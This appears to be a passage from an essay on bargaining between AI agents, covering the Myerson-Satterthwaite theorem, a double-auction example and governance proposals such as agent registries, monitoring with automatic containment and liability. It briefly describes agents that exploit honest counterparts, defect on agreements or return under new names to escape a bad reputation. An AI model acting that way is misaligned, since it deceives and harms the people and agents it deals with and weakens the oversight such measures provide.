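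A rule could remove this temptation by giving each side the whole gain from the trade. If the item is worth $500 to the seller and $600 to the buyer, the buyer would pay $500 and the seller would receive $600. Neither could improve its price by lying, but an outsider would have to supply the missing $100. Averaged over all pairs, including those that should not trade, the subsidy is about $167. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no efficient rule can work with a smaller average subsidy if both sides are free not to take part, so without a subsidy some worthwhile trades must fail.

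They also found that the best possible rule for selfish traders in this example transfers the item only if the buyer values it at least $250 more than the seller does. A simple procedure achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus $250, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus about $83. With values of $500 and $600, the seller asks for $583 and the buyer offers $483, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $100. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but since these are the least valuable ones, only about 16% of the total gain is lost.

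The theorem has exceptions. It assumes that each side's value could lie anywhere in a range and that the two ranges overlap. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on how much they value money. According to earlier research they cite, the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

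Two fully benevolent agents would not need any of these exceptions. Both want the item to go to whoever values it more, so they can tell each other the truth and reach an outcome that no unsubsidised rule can get from selfish agents. But if only the seller's agent is benevolent and honest, a selfish buyer's agent can use what it learns to push the price down.

### Who would supply the rules

A company that runs a marketplace can set the rules for every agent that trades there. When agents from different companies meet elsewhere, they have no common authority to do this. *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions*, an article from Tech Policy Press, proposes the law of the sea as a model because that law commits countries to cooperate with one another. The article suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point for a similar commitment.

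The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) makes a more detailed proposal, presenting the results of a workshop the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It recommends standard identities for agents, registries of models, tests of how agents behave when they meet other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and a way to report incidents early. It also recommends using liability law, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

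Only the last group of these measures directly changes what an agent's owner gains by defecting. Liability could work like the payment *t*. In the example dilemma, a defector gains 1 and a cooperating partner loses 2. If a court made defectors pay for the full harm, *t* would be 2, and cooperation would be dominant as long as the court caught more than half of them.

Such rules depend on facts that the other measures supply. A court can't collect damages from an agent whose owner it can't find, and a bad reputation does little to deter an agent that can return under a new name. Who would do this work is still an open question. The Cooperative AI Foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, addresses which governments, companies and other bodies are best placed to carry out each part.

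Companies would also need a reason to join. A company whose agents keep their agreements would gain from making them recognisable, but one whose agents exploit strangers would rather stay out. A voluntary registry could still work if other agents refused to deal with unregistered ones. However, the language models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment trusted partners without a record more than partners that had just cooperated. Developers would have to correct that tendency before a registry could help much.
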